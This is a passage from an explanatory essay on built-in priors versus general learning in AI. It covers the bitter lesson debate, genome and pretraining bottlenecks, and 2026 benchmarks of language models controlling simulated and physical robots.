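Priors are most useful when training examples are hard to produce. Simon Batzner and colleagues (2022) built NequIP, a network that predicts the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, and the researchers designed the network so that its predictions always do the same. NequIP outperformed other networks while using up to a thousand times less training data, which saves a lot of computation because each example requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation.

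Designers can sometimes move a prior from the network into the data. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a rule about rotation built into its architecture. AlphaFold 3 (2024) has no such rule and learned instead from randomly rotated copies of each structure. The network had to learn that rotating a protein does not change its shape, but its designers still supplied that prior by choosing to rotate the training data.

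One network can also pass its prior to another. Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone and improved them by training them to match the predictions of an already trained network. A convolutional network was a better teacher than a transformer, probably because the vision transformers picked up some of its inductive bias.

### The bitter lesson

Computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case against building in knowledge in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that over 70 years, AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and more general methods that could use much more computing power overtook those systems. Massive search won in chess, and statistical learning beat speech recognition systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal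 tract.

Sutton argues that researchers plan as if the amount of computing available to them were fixed, even though computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the price halves every two years. Over a two-year project, a shortcut that cuts the computing needed by a factor of ten is worth more than the price drop. After ten years, the same money buys 32 times as much computing, so the shortcut is no longer needed, and it is a handicap if it limits what the system can learn. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods that can find complicated knowledge, such as search and learning, and not the knowledge itself.

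In *A Better Lesson*, published days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that convolution itself encodes human knowledge about images, and that designing network architectures takes as much human ingenuity as the old methods did. Sutton had acknowledged that vision networks still used convolution. The vision transformer weakened Brooks's example a year later, although its designers still had to choose the patches and the attention mechanism.

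The bitter lesson is a generalisation from history, and it applies best where data and computing are plentiful. Chess programs can generate as many games as they need. Quantum calculations and robot experiments don't get cheaper as fast as chips do, so priors in those areas can stay useful for much longer. Sutton doesn't count all large models as successes for his lesson. In a 2025 interview, he argued that language models rely on knowledge people have already written down, when they should learn from their own experience.

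### How much innate machinery?

In October 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who did much to develop convolutional networks, debated at New York University whether AI needs more innate machinery. Marcus argued that it does. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he listed ten things he thought a learning system should start with. They include operations on variables and ways to represent causes, places, paths, objects, and what objects can be used for.

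Marcus's strongest argument was that systems said to learn from nothing had started with a lot built in. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, as starting from a blank slate, but its designers had given it the rules of the game, a method of searching ahead through possible moves, and convolution, which suits Go because a pattern of stones means much the same in different places on the board. By this argument, convolution, LeCun's most famous invention, is innate machinery.

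LeCun accepted that some built-in structure is necessary but wanted as little as possible. He thought most of what an intelligent system needs comes from unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels. Zador quotes LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake and learning from rewards is only the cherry on top.

Developers of language models have largely followed LeCun's approach. They train networks mostly by having them predict the next word of ordinary text, without building in rules for handling variables or causes. The resulting models can write working programs, which involves handling variables, so people don't need to supply everything on Marcus's list by hand, though the list may still describe what a capable system has to end up with. LeCun has since proposed a design with more structure than today's language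 models. According to *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024), it joins separate trainable modules, one of them an explicit model of the world, but training still determines what each module does.

### One general learner or many instincts?

Much of the argument about artificial systems depends on what brains do. Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defends what he calls the universal learning machine hypothesis, the view that individuals learn nearly all their mental skills. He contrasts it with evolved modularity, the view that natural selection built many separate mental tools.

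His best evidence comes from animals whose brain regions received unusual inputs. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted the nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The hearing cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets used it to see. But its map of preferred angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, so the two regions were not completely interchangeable.

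Zador also stresses that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, but he thinks this inherited wiring is the valuable part. He thinks the limited size of the genome may have favoured general wiring that works for many senses. He and Cannell agree that genes supply a general-purpose cortex, but they disagree on how much else genes supply and how hard it is to find a good general learner.

The evidence from young animals mostly favours Zador. Rat pups have organised grid cells before they can walk properly, and deer mice inherit the design of their burrows. Cannell thinks animals inherit only a few simple circuits, which could explain a chick's preference for face-like patterns but less easily explain a burrow's escape tunnel. The evidence from artificial systems is more favourable to Cannell, because developers now use transformers for text, images, sound and robot control with few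 changes to the design. This shows that one learning method can acquire very different skills with enough data, but it does not show that young animals could do the same with much less experience.

### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further on particular skills. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared pretraining to evolution in October 2025, in an essay responding to Sutton and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton wanted machines that learn from experience, as animals do. Karpathy answered that animals aren't blank slates, since a newborn zebra can run within minutes. He argued that developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining, which he called "crappy evolution", to give a model a starting point for further learning.

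In Karpathy's view, pretraining gives a network general abilities, such as learning from examples in its input, but also fills it with facts. He suspects that the facts hold the network back by encouraging it to rely on memory. He would like to remove most of them and keep a "cognitive core", which he thinks might need only about a billion weights.

A comparison of what each process passes on supports part of this. The model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

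| | Human evolution | Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it passes on | Rules for growing a brain, including how it learns | Finished connection strengths |
| How much | At most 6 billion bits | 64 billion bits, at one byte per weight |
| How much of the final wiring this could list | About one part in 600,000 | All of it |
| Source of information | Which ancestors survived and reproduced | Mostly text that people wrote |
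| Feedback | About one result per life | Corrections to all the weights, many thousands of times |

The model passes on about ten times as much information as a human genome can hold, although it has far fewer connections than a human brain. More importantly, pretraining has no genomic bottleneck, because every copy of the model starts with every weight. Zador made the same point about transfer learning, in which engineers reuse a network trained for one task as the starting point for another. He expected the genomic bottleneck to favour general wiring, an idea close to Karpathy's complaint about memorised facts. The genomic bottleneck algorithm of 2024 gave this idea some support, because networks with compressed starting connections sometimes learned new tasks faster.

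Pretraining has a different bottleneck, between the training text and the weights. At roughly four bytes a token, the text takes up about 60 terabytes and the weights eight gigabytes, so the network can't store most of the text. This compression of about 7,500-fold forces the network to learn patterns, though the weights can still hold a great many facts.

The source of the information also differs. Evolution's information came from which animals survived, and its results include hunger, fear and balance. Text mostly records what people learned during their lives, so pretraining is also like schooling, or like the traditions that animals pass on by copying one another. As one would expect from this, pretrained models started out with broad knowledge but little skill in moving a body.

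Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks evolution is the wrong model for AI development altogether. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he defines the analogy he rejects by three ingredients:

- an outer process, such as an automatic training method, searches for an inner algorithm;
- the outer process does most of the design work, and people don't understand the result;
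- the inner algorithm is the intelligent system, and works without the outer process.

Byrnes expected human-level AI to have at most two of these. He prefers to compare the human genome to the program code that engineers write to set up and train a network. Training then corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and engineers take over the role of evolution. His main argument is that automatic search is the best way to design things that are very complicated but need little computation to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so people have always invented them by hand, just as engineers designed aircraft without an evolutionary process.

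If a model's source code is compared to a genome, AI has a much tighter bottleneck than biology. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a simple program for training language models, has about 600 lines of code, or roughly 200,000 bits. That is about 1/30,000 of the human genome's capacity, although the program relies on large software libraries and the genome also has to build a body. But pretraining is a poor match for a human lifetime. A person who takes in 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, and Llama's training text was about 50,000 times longer. Pretraining takes the place of both evolution and lifetime learning, which is what Zador meant by "supervised evolution".

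Byrnes was right that people, not an evolutionary search, would design the learning algorithms that matter most. His prediction about the three ingredients looks weaker now. He argued that a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, couldn't build up new understanding as it worked, because its weights stopped changing after training. Later models also keep their weights fixed, but they can write notes and programs for themselves and use them in later attempts. It is still unclear whether this can replace changing the weights over months of work.

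### Zador's dishwasher

In 2019, Zador wrote that nobody could build a machine that could make a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher, and he doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough. He expected matching a mouse's abilities to be the hard part, and human reasoning to be only a small step further. AI developers instead reached advanced reasoning first, and by late 2026 were using it to control robots.

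Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

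The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes in playing melodies on a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus or fitting parts onto carts from a conveyor. But the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

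Models trained specifically to control robots do better on some jobs. In September 2025, the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid loading a dishwasher using a network trained on demonstrations, though the video doesn't show how often the robot fails. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that in a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid using this model succeeded in 96% of attempts to pick and pack parts, while a second model tracked the workflow.

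The robots worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they took metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long the task took. A factory also keeps the parts, bins and lighting much the same from day to day, which makes it an easier place to work than an unfamiliar kitchen.

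Tests on physical robots suggest that general models are improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a benchmark by the company XDOF in which two-armed robots try 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks and ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots, though most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

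Results were more mixed in a simulated contest described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four slightly older general models beat traditional robot systems at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a specialised system at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to hold the handles. Marcus's list of innate machinery included knowing what an object's parts are for, and the model seems to have had this knowledge without using it.

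Hand-built knowledge can also hurt performance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells training data. When the model controlled the robot directly from what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a harder object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of hand-programmed movements, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier test. The menu limited what the model could do, much as Sutton would have predicted.

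Zador's doubt therefore holds up only in part. Machines that learn from data can load a dishwasher, and general models succeed at many physical tasks that nobody designed them for. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and the model painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five rounds. We can't tell how much of this progress came from scale, because companies change their training methods along with model size and publish few details of either.

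But no robot has the range or reliability of a mouse, and robots are still slow. In one set of instruction-following tasks in the simulated contest, a model took 32.5 minutes on average. Robots also learn far less efficiently than people, according to a Google DeepMind researcher cited in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026).

The five practice attempts fit Zador's broader theory well. He argued that animals learn quickly because they are born with a good scaffold, and these models can learn a new task quickly because pretraining gave them one. The models' scaffold, however, came from data, with little direct design by people.

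### Flying on a bee's power budget

Marshall and Barron argue that transformers, despite their success, are a poor choice for many robots. A transformer has few inductive biases, so it needs a vast amount of training data, and data for robots are much more expensive to collect than text. Running one also takes a lot of memory. They estimate that even the smallest version of Llama 3.1 needs 20 to 100 gigabytes, so a robot has to carry a powerful graphics processor or connect wirelessly to one elsewhere.

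A honeybee's brain occupies little more than a cubic millimetre and probably has fewer than half a billion synapses, yet it can guide long foraging flights. Marshall and Barron attribute this to the brain's structure. It has separate modules whose wiring matches regularities in the world, such as the pattern of polarised light around the sun, which the bee uses as a compass. A transformer repeats the same block many times and has to learn every such regularity from examples. Marshall and Barron conclude that engineers should revisit the bitter lesson now that researchers have detailed maps of insect brains.

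Marshall is Opteran's Founder Science Officer and a shareholder, and Barron is an unpaid member of its academic advisory board. They declare this in the paper, which is an argument based on other people's research and reports no experiment comparing the two approaches.

Their case about power is strong. A top graphics processor draws about 700 watts, roughly 14,000 times as much as a flying honeybee. The battery of a typical 250-gram drone holds about 18 watt-hours, which would run such a processor for a minute and a half. Opteran's Flow needed less than half a watt. Robots can use smaller processors, and chips with fixed weights, like the HC1, may reduce the gap further, but a 14,000-fold gap could shrink a great deal and still be large. Large models are also expensive to run. Toropov put the cost of each attempt with GPT-6 Astra at about $5.

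Their comparison of training times is less fair. They contrast transformers, which need long training, with bees, which can fly without practice and need only about 20 minutes of flights around the hive to learn to navigate. But they also say that evolution "pre-trained" animal brains on a planetary scale. The transformer's training should therefore be compared with hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and the bee's 20 minutes with a pretrained model's practice on a new task, such as the five attempts in the Artificial Analysis test.

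Results from 2026 have also made some of their objections out of date. They wrote that transformers only match inputs to outputs, without reasoning, and become unreliable outside their training data. But GPT-6.2 Astra worked out chess moves, sums and melodies in rooms it had not encountered before, then carried them out with simulated hands. It still failed often, but mostly at gripping and placing things.

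Small robots may not need hand-copied insect circuits either. Engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, as Touvron and colleagues did with images, and put only the small one on the robot. In June 2025, Google DeepMind released a version of its robot model that runs on the robot itself and can learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. But it controls robot arms, which can draw power from the wall, and a drone the weight of a bee is a much harder case.

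A fair test would give both approaches the same drone, obstacle course and half-watt power limit. Insect-like control has the best chance on narrow tasks with unchanging physics, such as staying in the middle of a corridor or holding a course by the sun. A prior about such things has a squared bias (*b*²) close to zero, so more data would never make it a handicap. There is no known insect circuit to copy for tasks such as loading a dishwasher.
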